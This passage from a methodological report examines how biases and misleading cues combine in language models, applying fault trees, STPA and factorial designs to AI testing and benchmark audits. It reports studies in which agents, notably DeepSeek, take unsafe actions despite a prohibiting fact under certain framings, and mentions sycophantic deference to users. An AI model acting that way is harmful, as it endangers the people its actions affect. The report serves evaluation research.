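The researchers held the total error rate at 30% in every row and split it among the four types in the last one, so the combined prompts contain a greater variety of errors but no more of them. Their increase of 5.0 points should therefore be compared with the average of the four separate increases, which is 4.7 points when weighted by each type's share of the mixture. Comparing it with the sum of those increases, 18.8 points, would make the combined effect look strongly subadditive. The weighted average shows little sign of any interaction, at least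 if the harm from each type grows in proportion to its frequency. To test added exposure, the researchers would have had to keep each type at its own rate and let the total grow.

They did add exposure in another part of the study, where they put errors in the instruction, the test sentence, or both. The condition with both contained all the errors of the other two. On WinoBias, errors in the instruction alone mostly didn't increase bias, and errors in both places had about the same effect as errors in the sentence alone, or a slightly smaller one.

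Another combination in the main result is learner errors with a stereotype that favours the wrong answer. The next table gives the share of wrong answers in all four conditions, again with errors in about 30% of the words. The last two columns give the interaction contrasts, which are calculated from these shares.

| Model | Matches stereotype, clean | Matches, with errors | Contradicts stereotype, clean | Contradicts, with errors | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds |
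|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0% | 15.1% | 40.2% | 49.5% | +5.2 | +0.01 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 5.3% | 9.9% | 21.3% | 32.1% | +6.2 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 15.0% | 29.3% | 38.0% | +3.0 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.7% | 8.2% | 16.1% | 24.9% | +5.3 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% | 21.3% | +5.5 | −0.19 |

In percentage points, the combination is superadditive in all five models. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that models fall back on stereotypes when errors make a sentence harder to understand, and they quote written reasoning in which models do this. In log-odds, however, the contrast is close to zero in every model and slightly negative in four. A stereotype that always pulls equally hard, plus errors that always do equal damage, would produce nearly the same figures. So the models may rely on the stereotype just as much in clean sentences, where the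 grammar is usually clear enough to outweigh it. (These log-odds come from average error rates and ignore differences between sentences.)

### Attributes that crowd each other out

In other experiments, a second cue added less than it did alone. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models conversations in which users hinted at their race, gender or age, for instance by mentioning a holiday or using slang. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. Some conversations hinted at two attributes. For comparison, the researchers replaced the hints at only one of the two with neutral text.

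In three of the models, they measured how far the recommendations moved from those in a neutral conversation by comparing the meaning of the films' plot summaries. With hints at two attributes, the shift was on average 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts, or 62% to 72% of that predicted sum. They also report a slope of 0.39 to 0.49 between the predicted and observed shifts. The slope is a different measure from this percentage, and noise in the predicted shifts flattens it.

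Part of the shortfall may come from how the shift is measured. Almost any change to a conversation changes the recommendations a little, and a distance counts every such change as a positive shift. Adding two separate shifts therefore counts this background change twice. The term $p_{00}$ corrects the same error in the interaction contrast.

Yan and colleagues also measured the share of recommended films that fit a stereotype, this time including the neutral conversation in the contrast. Only 3 of 180 contrasts were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the average contrast for the first attribute in each pair was −0.07 percentage points. The effects therefore look almost exactly additive on this outcome and subadditive on the other, although with 50 conversations per condition the study could have missed moderate interactions in particular cases.

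A few hints changed each other's effects. In Llama-3-8B, hints that a user was Black rather than White raised the share of race-stereotyped films by 26 percentage points when other hints suggested a woman, but by 10 points when they suggested a man. This was one of 12 significant results among 405 comparisons of this type. Eleven of the 12 came from two models, and two other models had none.

Some of the competition between attributes may come from the format, because a film chosen for one attribute can displace a film chosen for another in a list of five. In five of Llama's six combinations of race and gender, lists with more race-stereotyped films tended to have fewer gender-stereotyped ones. The model's internal activity reflected both attributes, so it had not ignored either one. The researchers approximated the internal change caused by two hints together as a weighted sum of the changes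 caused by each hint alone. The weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, whereas exact addition would give 1 for both. The researchers could not tell whether the subadditivity arises from the part of the internal change that this approximation misses or later, when the model turns its internal state into recommendations.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found a more extreme form of crowding out. They asked eight models to predict how groups of Americans would answer survey questions, and compared 21 million predictions with 15 rounds of Pew Research Center surveys. Each group was defined by one, two or three attributes, such as being Black or being Republican. A model's error for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of its errors for Black people and for Republicans if it uses both attributes, or just one of those errors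 if it uses only one attribute.

Depending on the model, a single attribute was a better match than the sum in 75% to 82% of cases. But noise favours single attributes, because the sum is compared with whichever of the two matches better. The researchers therefore simulated both possibilities using GPT-4o-mini's own errors and noise. A single attribute was the better match 40.3% of the time when the simulated errors added up, and 84.3% of the time when the simulated model used only one attribute. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78.4%, close to the result for using only one attribute.

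They also found that the error for two attributes together was typically only 0.59 times the sum of the errors for each attribute alone. This ratio is less informative than it seems, because every error includes the model's general misjudgement of Americans, which the sum counts twice. The ratio would be 0.5 even if the attributes had no effect on either the model or real people. When the researchers corrected their main comparison for this double counting, their conclusion stayed the same.

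The most convincing comparison measures how far each group's answers differ from the average American's. For GPT-4o-mini, adding the differences for two attributes predicted the combined group's difference better than either attribute alone in 9.3% of cases, whereas perfect addition with the same noise would have given 29.7%. For real people, the figures were 44.4% and 49.3%. The effects of two attributes therefore come close to adding up in real people, but not in the model.

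With three attributes, the full sum was the best match in only 7.8% to 10.0% of cases. Instructions didn't help. A single attribute best explained 79.7% of Claude Haiku 4.5's cases without these instructions, 83.1% when it was asked to take both attributes into account, and 85.5% when it was asked to reason step by step. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than the older ones in a test on two survey rounds. The models kept the attribute that matters more in reality in only 53% to 58% of cases, against 50% to 52% by chance. If misleading cues behave like this, a tester can't assume that the strongest one will determine the joint effect.

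### A superadditive failure in one model of six

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents respond to a fact that makes an action unsafe. It used 300 pairs of situations that were identical except for one such fact, for example whether a policy permits or prohibits an upload. An agent's sensitivity is how often it takes the proposed action in the safe version minus how often it does so in the unsafe version. Sensitivity is 100 points for an ideal agent and 0 for one that ignores the fact.

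The researchers varied two factors. They presented the choice either as a checkpoint, where the agent only records a decision, or as a natural continuation of its task. They also either limited the agent to taking the action or stopping, or let it choose other actions too. These factors are features of a situation rather than biases, but they combine in the same way.

| Model | Checkpoint, two options | Checkpoint, free choice | Natural, two options | Natural, free choice | Interaction in lost sensitivity |
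|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 | −12.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 | −28.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 | −18.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | −13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | +24.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 | −16.1 |

Chen and colleagues report these interactions with the opposite signs (+12.1 to +28.0 points for five models and −24.1 for DeepSeek) because they count gains in sensitivity. Someone looking for compound failures should instead count losses from the checkpoint with two options, where most of the models do best. Counted this way, the loss is subadditive in five models. In Mistral, for instance, the natural presentation alone lowers sensitivity by 24.9 points, but both changes together lower it by only 6.6.

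DeepSeek is the exception. Free choice alone lowers its sensitivity by 8.3 points, and the natural presentation alone raises it by 1.0. Together they lower it by 31.4 points, from an original 41.1. A tester who changed one factor at a time would have expected a drop of about 7 points and missed most of the actual drop.

This result probably doesn't depend on the scale. In closely matching conditions elsewhere in the study, DeepSeek took the safe action in at least 99.9% of trials. If it did so in all four conditions here, it took the unsafe action in about 59% of trials with neither change, 67% with free choice alone, 58% with the natural presentation alone and 90% with both. The contrast in log-odds is then about +1.6, so the failure is superadditive on that scale too. DeepSeek never chose an alternative action in 7,200 trials, but being allowed to seems to have mattered, though only under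 the natural presentation.

The study covers only the agent's first response in a simulated environment. The checkpoint instructions also changed several things at once, such as telling the agent that no tool would run and that there would be no further turn, so the researchers can't say which part of the presentation interacts with free choice.

### What may explain the differences

Results can vary a lot between models, even on the same test. *BiAxisBias* (2026), which varied four features of prompts in a test of social bias, found that the pairwise interaction that was strongest overall differed sixfold in size across seven models. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing one cognitive bias on top of another, because it measured models' biases after a biased user message. Average bias rose by 0.022 to 0.051 in six of eight models, from starting levels between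 0.34 and 0.44. It hardly changed in GPT-4o and fell by 0.064 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study separates the effect of having any such message from the effect of its content, and in GPT-4o the two cancelled out. A tester who adds a biased message therefore also needs a neutral message as a control.

One possible reason for the differences between models is that some represent several biases in a similar way. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared the patterns of internal activity that go with different misleading cues. In Qwen, the patterns for four cues, including a suggested answer and a distracting fact, were similar (0.72 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the same direction). Not all of the other model families showed this overlap. Biases with a shared direction may add up while others act separately, but this is conjecture,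 because none of these studies measured both the overlap and the joint effect of the same cues.

The task may also matter. In the experiments on weak cues, each cue could only push towards one of two answers, so all effects fell on a single scale. Hints about race and age, by contrast, favour different films for the same five places in a list. The strength of the cues may matter too. A model might treat one explicit attribute as its main description of a person, whereas it has no similar reason to single out one animal in a list. Both explanations are guesses, but an experiment could distinguish between them by naming two attributes and asking a yes-or-no question on which both favour the same answer. If their effects added up in log-odds, competition for places in the list would be the better explanation.

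The researchers' selection of cues accounts for the size of the flips in the experiments on weak cues, but not for the fit of the additive formula, which also fitted random prompts where nobody had selected anything.

The radiology cues from the start of the report resemble those in the weak-cue experiments in one way, since each question has a single correct answer and the cues favour wrong answers. If the cues all favour the same wrong option, adding their effects in log-odds is therefore a reasonable first forecast. The main alternative is that one cue overrides the others, so accuracy with all three would be about the same as with that cue alone. If the cues favour different wrong options, neither forecast is reliable, because the cues may partly cancel out.

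## Listing the weaknesses that could combine

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the cues in advance. Someone testing a real AI system first has to work out which cues matter, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Twenty cues that can each be present or absent make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations overall. Engineers who analyse reactors, aircraft and missiles have the same problem with faulty components, and their methods can help a tester narrow the combinations to a list short enough to test.

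### Start from the harmful error

Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) distinguish inductive from deductive analysis in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An inductive analysis starts from a fault and traces its effects on the system, while a deductive analysis starts from a failure of the whole system and works back to its possible causes. Most bias tests are inductive, since the tester picks a bias and watches what happens. Working backwards suits compound failures better, because the analyst has to ask at each step what else must be true for the error to occur.

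Vesely and colleagues warn that the analysis becomes unmanageable if analysts define the error too generally, and narrow if they define it too specifically. For the Minuteman missile, three well-chosen events, such as accidental ignition of the motor, were enough to cover the whole system. For an invented assistant that suggests diagnoses to hospital doctors, "gives bad advice" is too general and "mistakes a rib fracture for a tumour in patients under 40" is too specific. "Endorses a diagnosis that the patient's scan contradicts" is about right.

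This wording also leaves the cause open. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, advise against naming a component or a cause at this stage, because analysts then overlook less obvious causes. "Gives in to the doctor's opinion" would be a poor starting point because it names a cause.

The next step is to list what might contribute to the error. Reports of past incidents are one source, and a suspected cause can be listed before it is confirmed. For example, the list could include the three changes that OpenAI named in its account of the GPT-4o update.

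Earlier single-bias tests can also supply cues for the list. A small effect in such a test is no reason to drop a cue, because small effects can combine into a large one, as in the threshold model. A cue that does no harm alone can matter too. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek's superadditive loss depended on the natural presentation, which was harmless by itself, so a tester who kept only the factors that did harm alone would have left that presentation out.

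The third source is the system as people use it. Besides the user's question, the model may receive a system prompt, a stored user profile, search results, earlier messages and the output of tools. A tester who sends bare questions to the model leaves all of these out. It helps to follow one real request from start to finish and write down everything that reaches the model.

### Why single-fault analysis misses combinations

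The obvious way to organise such a list is *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA). Engineers go through a system part by part, list the ways each part can fail, and record the effects and severity of each failure. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) requires analysts to treat each failure they study as "the only failure in the system". Applying this rule to biases leads to the usual tests of one bias at a time.

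The rule has exceptions, and two carry over well to AI. If nobody would notice the first failure, the analyst has to consider what a second would add. For example, a slight increase in a model's deference to users may cause no visible errors until another cue appears. Analysts must also examine a backup under the conditions that make it necessary, so a filter for misleading details needs testing on prompts that contain them. The Department of Defense also requires analysts to identify dangerous multiple failures, but in the basic procedure they still examine failures one at a time.

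For reliable hardware, ignoring combinations of individually harmless failures makes little difference. Vesely and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers working in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of its failures an amplifier goes "open", which does no harm while the other one works. The analysis counts all other failures as critical by themselves, and these failures give the system a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the amplifiers fail independently, the chance that both go open is $0.0009^2$, or less than one in a million, so ignoring that pair leaves out about 0.4% of the risk.

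Misleading cues are much more common than amplifier faults. If one cue appears in 10% of prompts and another in 5%, both appear in one prompt in 200 even if they are unrelated. At such rates, pairs of cues can easily cause more errors than single faults do.

Engineers can extend the method to pairs with a *double failure matrix*, a table that crosses every fault with every other. In their handbook, Vesely and colleagues apply it to a fuel system with two parallel lines and two valves in each. Each valve can stick open or closed, which makes eight possible faults. No single fault cuts off the fuel or makes it impossible to shut off, but six of the 24 pairs of faults in different valves do. But they call finding every combination of faults in a complex system "a truly Herculean task", and they recommend the matrix only for fairly simple systems.

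According to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986. It then began to make more use of fault trees, which directly represent combinations of failures.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Bell Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962 (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *JFTA-Bench*). The analyst puts the harmful event at the top and breaks it down into more basic events, connected by logical gates. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough, while an AND gate means all of them must occur.

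Vesely and colleagues use a water supply as an example. Two pumps feed a reactor through one valve, and either pump is enough. The reactor gets no water if the valve fails closed OR if pump 1 AND pump 2 both fail. The fault tree for this failure has two *minimal cut sets*, which are sets of faults that together cause the failure, with none that could be left out. One is the valve failure alone, and the other is the failure of both pumps. Analysts can draw the same logic as several different trees, but the minimal cut sets are always the same.

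A cut set with one member is a single point of failure, and a single-bias test can find it if the test includes that cause. Cut sets with two or more members are the candidates for compound failures.

Vesely and colleagues also describe a check for missing combinations. Each event under an OR gate should be a more specific version of the event above it, not a cause of it, as "valve closed by human error" is of "valve closed". If "the doctor names a wrong diagnosis" stands under an OR gate below "the assistant endorses a wrong diagnosis", it is a cause, so the analyst has probably forgotten an AND gate and should ask what else has to be present.

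Here is a tree for the hospital assistant, with invented causes and chances. Each chance is the share of requests in which its cause is present.

- A: the doctor confidently names a wrong diagnosis (0.1).
- B: a misleading detail in the patient's history favours the same diagnosis (0.05).
- C: an outdated guideline among the search results favours it too (0.02).
- D: the system attaches another patient's scan (0.001).

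Suppose that the assistant endorses the wrong diagnosis if A and B are both present, if A and C are, or if D is. If the four causes are independent, the chance of B or C is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.069$. The chance that A occurs with at least one of them is $0.1 \times 0.069 = 0.0069$. Including D gives

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1-(1-0.0069)(1-0.001) \approx 0.0079,$$

or about 0.79% of requests. Simply adding the chances of the three cut sets gives 0.80%, which is slightly too high because it counts some requests twice.

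| Cause removed | Failure rate left | Share of failures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A: doctor's wrong diagnosis | 0.10% | 87% |
| B: misleading detail | 0.30% | 62% |
| C: outdated guideline | 0.60% | 24% |
| D: wrong patient's scan | 0.69% | 13% |

The shares total more than 100% because removing either member of a pair prevents the same failures. Only D causes failures on its own, so a team that tested one cause at a time would find D, fix it and prevent 13% of the failures. A would look harmless in that test, but removing it prevents about 87% of the failures because it belongs to both pairs. A team with time for only a few experiments should start with causes that appear in several likely cut sets.

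### Failures in which every part works

A fault tree shows how faults can lead to an accident, but some accidents happen when nothing has broken. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is used to find unsafe interactions between parts that may each work as specified. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples involves car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the parked rental cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

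The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a more complicated case. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when very sensitive sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which engineers could have expected, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded, but its engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. It shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

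STPA has four steps. First, analysts define the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Second, they draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. Third, they identify commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Fourth, they work out scenarios in which those commands might occur.

In the hospital example, the loss is a patient receiving the wrong treatment. The doctor controls the treatment and relies on the assistant for part of the feedback. Suppose one program shortens patient records by removing dates, and the assistant treats every listed diagnosis as current, both as their designers intended. A condition the patient recovered from years ago would then look like a present illness. Testing either part alone would find nothing wrong. A later experiment could test two factors that a list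 of known biases would not contain: whether the record includes dates, and whether the assistant treats diagnoses as current.

Leveson and Thomas, two of STPA's main proponents, make the strong claim that in comparative evaluations it found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. STPA users can still miss scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing them, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can check for missing ones.

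The methods also differ in their use of probabilities. Leveson and Thomas object to assigning failure probabilities to software and people, because neither fails at random as a worn part might. The objection is weaker for a language model, since testers can measure how often it errs on a set of prompts, but the measured rate applies only to prompts like those in the set.

For most AI systems, it makes sense to use STPA to find possible causes and a fault tree to arrange them into combinations. Failure modes and effects analysis is still useful as a checklist of single weaknesses, but a clean result is not evidence that pairs of weaknesses are harmless.

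### Which combinations to keep

A combination deserves a test if it occurs in use, and testers can check this by counting how often its members appear together in a sample of real requests. Multiplying their separate frequencies is not a safe substitute. In the hospital tree, the misleading detail is present in 5% of requests. But the same mistaken doctor may supply both cues. If the detail is present in 30% of the requests in which the doctor names the wrong diagnosis, and its overall frequency is still 5%, the failure rate rises from 0.79% to 3.2%. (In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason.)

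Vesely and colleagues give the general formula for two events under an AND gate,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A),$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance of B when A is present. They warn that the result can be much larger than $P(A)P(B)$. Counting pairs in real requests avoids the problem, although it takes a large sample to find rare ones.

The weaknesses in a combination should also push towards the same wrong answer. Testers can usually judge this from the content of the cues, but they have to check each question separately. For example, *SocialStigmaQA* (2023) tests for prejudice against people with stigmatised conditions or identities, and the biased answer is "yes" to some of its questions and "no" to others. A model that tends to answer "no" will therefore look more prejudiced on some questions and less prejudiced on others. If testers average the results over all questions,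 this tendency and the prejudice might seem not to combine at all.

This filter can remove combinations that matter. It would have removed the crossover in Litvak's phishing experiment, for example, because each security prompt helped on its own. Keeping a few combinations that seem harmless or opposed, preferably common ones, is a useful check on the filter.

Severity can justify an exception to the frequency rule. The Department of Defense's severity scale runs from minor failures, which only require unscheduled repairs, to catastrophic ones, which may kill someone or destroy a weapon system. A combination that occurs once in 100,000 requests is worth testing if it could lead to a fatal dose, but may not be if it only leads to a clumsy sentence.

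### What a fault tree leaves out

Faults in a tree are either present or absent. Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, are hard to represent, and most biases are partial too. An expert's opinion can be tentative or emphatic, and even an emphatic one misleads a model only some of the time. For biases that mislead only sometimes, the handbook has a gate that lets the analyst state how often the failure follows when its conditions are present. If A and B, or A and C, cause the hospital assistant to fail only 40% of the time, the failure rate drops to 0.38%, and removing A prevents 73% of failures instead of 87%.

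Even this correction assumes that A alone never causes the error. In the threshold model, errors occur whether there are no biases, one or several, but at different rates. A minimal cut set then has no exact meaning, and the tester needs an error rate for every combination instead. The tree is still useful for deciding which combinations to measure, but its percentages should not go into a safety report as estimates.

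The chances also depend on the context. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), a test of how stereotyping varies across 360 contexts, warns that bias scores from tests under fixed conditions may not generalise. A rate measured on exam questions may not hold in an emergency department, where doctors write shorter and more confident messages. Testers can draw a separate tree for each setting or include the setting among the factors.

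The most serious limit is that a tree contains only what its builders thought of. Vesely and colleagues say that the faults in it are not exhaustive and cover only those the analyst finds most credible. Suppose the misleading detail and the outdated guideline are together enough to cause a failure, without any opinion from the doctor, but the hospital tree omits this pair. The true failure rate is then 0.88% instead of 0.79%, which is a small error. But removing A now prevents only 77% of the failures and leaves a rate of 0.20%, twice what the team expected.

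Omissions matter more as a system gets safer. Vesely and colleagues describe a system whose designers add a backup, which reduces the chance of the failures they considered from one in 1,000 to one in a million. If causes outside the analysis have a one in 10,000 chance of making the system fail, they now account for most of the risk, and the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than its designers believe.

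Language models can help draft fault trees. For *JFTA-Bench*, Wang and colleagues had experts write three trees for machines and other complex systems, and language models then produced the other 123. Human experts reviewed the drafts for logical correctness. Such a review can find a wrong gate but may not reveal a missing cause. A better check is whether the tree can account for recent incidents that were not used to draft it.

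### Auditing an existing benchmark

Many teams will start with a benchmark someone else wrote. In *Better Bias Benchmarking of Language Models via Multi-factor Analysis*, Powers, Baldini and colleagues (2025) offer a way to find out which combinations of factors such a benchmark contains. They sort factors into three types. Domain factors describe the subject of a prompt, such as the social group it mentions. Prompt factors describe its wording, and model factors cover the model and its settings. They write that earlier analyses of such benchmarks compared only one to three factors at a time.

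Their *coverage analysis* examines which biases the benchmark tests with respect to these factors. An auditor can cross-tabulate each pair of factors and look for cells with few or no prompts. Some cells will be empty because the combination is impossible. The others are gaps, and counts from real requests show which gaps matter.

The team had already published a short example. In *Statistical Bias in Bias Benchmark Design*, Powers, Baldini and colleagues (2024) audited the race and ethnicity questions in BBQ, a widely known benchmark that tests for stereotypes through question answering. They identified eight factors, including the stereotyped group, the group it is compared with, the stereotype, gender and the prompt format. Multiplying the numbers of each factor's possible values gives 460,800 combinations, many of them meaningless, so no benchmark could include them all.

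An audit of the BBQ bias benchmark found gaps that affect its results. BBQ compares Roma people with only a few other groups. If a model favours those groups, an analyst could overstate the effect of mentioning Roma. BBQ's analysis also left out gender, although many of the prompts are gendered. It found bias against African Americans, but more than half of the nearly 2,000 prompts had male subjects, so part of the effect could come from gender or from the combination of gender and race.

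Powers and colleagues also recommend a reference value for every factor, for example a prompt that mentions no social characteristics. These values matter for compound failures because they supply $p_{00}$ in the interaction contrast.

A large benchmark can lack an entire kind of combination. *SocialStigmaQA* crosses 93 stigmas with 37 question templates and three prompt styles, and adds 37 baseline prompts without a stigma, for a total of 10,360 prompts. It covers stigmas well across templates and styles, but no prompt contains more than one stigma, so all 4,278 possible pairs of stigmas are missing.

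An auditor who checked only whether each factor appears somewhere would miss pairs of factors that were never tested together. The radiology study from the start of the report would pass that check, and only a cross-tabulation of its cues would show the missing pairs.

An audit should also list the outcomes the benchmark scores. The tests of the combined GPT-4o update, for instance, did not score sycophancy.

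## Running factorial experiments on a few biases

Adding a short list of biases that might combine to a prompt one at a time measures the effect of each alone but, as with the radiology cues, not their interactions. For three on/off factors A, B and C, this method tests four conditions (000, 100, 010 and 001, where the digits give the settings of A, B and C), and measuring an interaction requires conditions with at least two factors on.

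Engineers often work in the opposite direction and remove one component at a time from a complete system, which they call *ablation*. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) gives the example of two components that help only when combined. Adding either one alone achieves nothing, so both look useless. Removing either one from the full system does damage, so both look essential. Neither experiment reveals that each component depends on the other. (With exactly three factors, doing both experiments covers all eight combinations. With four, it covers 10 of 16.)

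### The full factorial

A full factorial design runs every combination of the factors' chosen levels, which means 8 conditions for three on/off factors, 16 for four and 32 for five. The eight error rates of a three-factor design are enough to calculate three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction.

The extra conditions don't necessarily require extra answers. If a tester collects 800 answers, adding one factor at a time leaves 200 per condition, so each single effect compares 200 answers with 200. The full factorial has only 100 per condition, but each main effect compares 400 answers with a factor on to 400 with it off, so its random error is about 30% smaller. The tester can estimate interactions from the same answers, though the random error of a pairwise contrast is twice that of a main effect.

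Testers also need to compare the joint condition with the sum of the biases' separate effects. Many audits report an interaction if a combination does worse than each of its parts alone, but two biases that only add up will also do that. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions and tested 738 pairs of personal attributes in each. The audits' rule, with the usual significance test, found an average of 66.1 false interactions per dataset, while comparing each pair with an additive formula fitted to all the data found 0.09.

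*Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) reports a factorial experiment on a system that retrieves documents before answering. One retrieval feature raised the quality score by 0.29 on its own but by only about 0.06 once a check on the finished answer was in place. Testing one feature at a time would have missed this overlap. The result calls for caution, though, because this was the only one of eleven interactions whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and with eleven independent intervals there is a 43% chance that at least one will exclude zero by chance alone. The interaction also shrank when other language models graded the answers.

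### Four conditions instead of eight

In a *fractional factorial design*, the tester runs only a planned subset of the conditions. One half of a three-factor design consists of 000, 011, 101 and 110. Each factor is on in two conditions and off in two, so the tester can calculate what looks like a main effect for each. The following table uses invented error rates for two models to show why that number may not be a main effect. In the first model, A does nothing, and B and C do harm only when both are present. In the second, the effects add, with A lowering the error rate by 10 points and B and C each raising it by 10.

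| Condition (A, B, C) | B and C harmful only together | Effects add |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 10% | 10% |
| 011 | 30% | 30% |
| 101 | 10% | 10% |
| 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 001 | 10% | 20% |
| 010 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% |
| 111 | 30% | 20% |

The first four rows are identical, so a tester who ran only those could not tell the models apart. In both cases A would seem to lower the error rate by 10 points. The reason is that switching A on always changes something else too. In the two conditions with A, exactly one of B and C is on, while in the two without A, they are both on or both off. In symbols,

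$$\frac{p_{101}+p_{110}}{2}-\frac{p_{000}+p_{011}}{2} = (\text{main effect of } A)-\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{interaction of } B \text{ and } C).$$

Statisticians call these two effects *aliased*. Collecting more answers from the same four conditions would not separate them, but running the other four would, because the interaction enters with a plus sign there. *Generators and defining relationships* notes that the two halves together are the full factorial.

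NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes how to find aliases without trying out examples. You write "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, then multiply the columns of the design. In the four conditions above, A × B × C is always −1, so A always has the opposite sign from B × C and is aliased with that interaction. By the same reasoning, B is aliased with the interaction of A and C, and C with that of A and B. *The 2k Fractional Factorial Designs* (Box and Hunter, 1961) is a classic paper on the subject.

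### When a fraction is safe

A design's *resolution* measures how badly it mixes effects. It is the number of factors in the shortest product that stays constant across all conditions, usually written as a Roman numeral. The four-run design has resolution III because A × B × C is constant.

| On/off factors | Full design | Half | Resolution | What the half mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | III | Main effects with pairwise interactions |
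| 4 | 16 | 8 | IV | Pairwise interactions with one another |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | V | Pairwise with three-way interactions |

According to JMP's *Resolution in Screening Designs* (2026), a design of resolution R contains every combination of any R − 1 factors. The four-run design therefore includes all four combinations of A and B, but it cannot measure their interaction because the levels of A and B determine the level of C. Including every pair of levels in a test set is enough to trigger some failures, which is the basis of covering arrays, but not enough to identify their causes.

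Fractional designs are safe if the effects mixed into an estimate are small, which NIST calls the "sparsity of effects" assumption. Compound failures can violate it. If B and C add 20 points to the error rate only when both are present, each has a main effect of 10 points, and their interaction shifts the estimate for A by another 10, as much as a real main effect. Even a resolution V design can mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a failure adds 20 points only when C, D and E are all present. A 16-run half of a five-factor design would correctly show interactions of equal size between C and D, C and E, and D and E. It would also show an interaction of the same size between A and B, which have nothing to do with the failure.

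The assumption looks better for many weak cues. In Boix-Adsera and Tessler's animal lists, combinations of three or more animals mattered little. It would be reasonable to screen such cues with a fractional factorial analysed in log-odds, then run a full factorial on the few that seem to interact. SAS, a maker of statistical software, recommends a resolution V design where resources allow, and otherwise a resolution IV design with further runs to separate any significant aliased interactions.

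The choice between a full and a fractional factorial also depends on what each condition costs. For cues in a prompt, most of the cost is in generating answers, and the same number of answers can be spread over more conditions without losing precision on the main effects. So with up to about five on/off cues, there is little reason to run less than the full factorial. Fractional designs are more useful when each condition requires training a model or rebuilding a database. For the three named changes in OpenAI's April 2025 update, training four models instead of eight would have halved the cost. But it could not have separated the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the interaction of memory and fresher data, which makes it a poor choice when the dispute is about whether the changes interacted.

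Researchers should also check the design they actually ran, because missing runs can create new aliases. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned to test 242 configurations of a retrieval system, but rate limits and database problems allowed only 167. Those were enough to estimate the main effects and 28 pairwise interactions, but they left out one level of a four-level factor.

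### Three constraints on code generation

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran a full factorial on features that developers routinely combine. Each of the three factors had three levels:

- Output format: none, JSON or XML (two standard ways of structuring data).
- Persona: none, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience.
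- Urgency: none, a request for thoroughness and accuracy, or an emergency in which the user's job is at risk.

The researchers tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems, using all 27 prompts for each problem, for a total of 22,140 evaluations. An answer passed if its code passed every test for that problem.

Jadhav and colleagues predicted the pass rate for each of the eight combinations with all three constraints by adding the three single effects to the baseline. GPT-4o-mini fell below the prediction every time, by 7.6 points on average and 12.2 at worst. GPT-4o fell short by 4.2 points on average. The two GPT-4.1 models did slightly better than predicted, by 1.3 and 1.7 points. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o models suffer "super-additive degradation", which tests of single constraints would miss.

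The departure from additivity is real, but this description of it is misleading. Writing $y$ for the pass rate, with the subscripts showing whether format, persona and urgency are present, the researchers calculated

$$y_{111}-y_{100}-y_{010}-y_{001}+2y_{000}.$$

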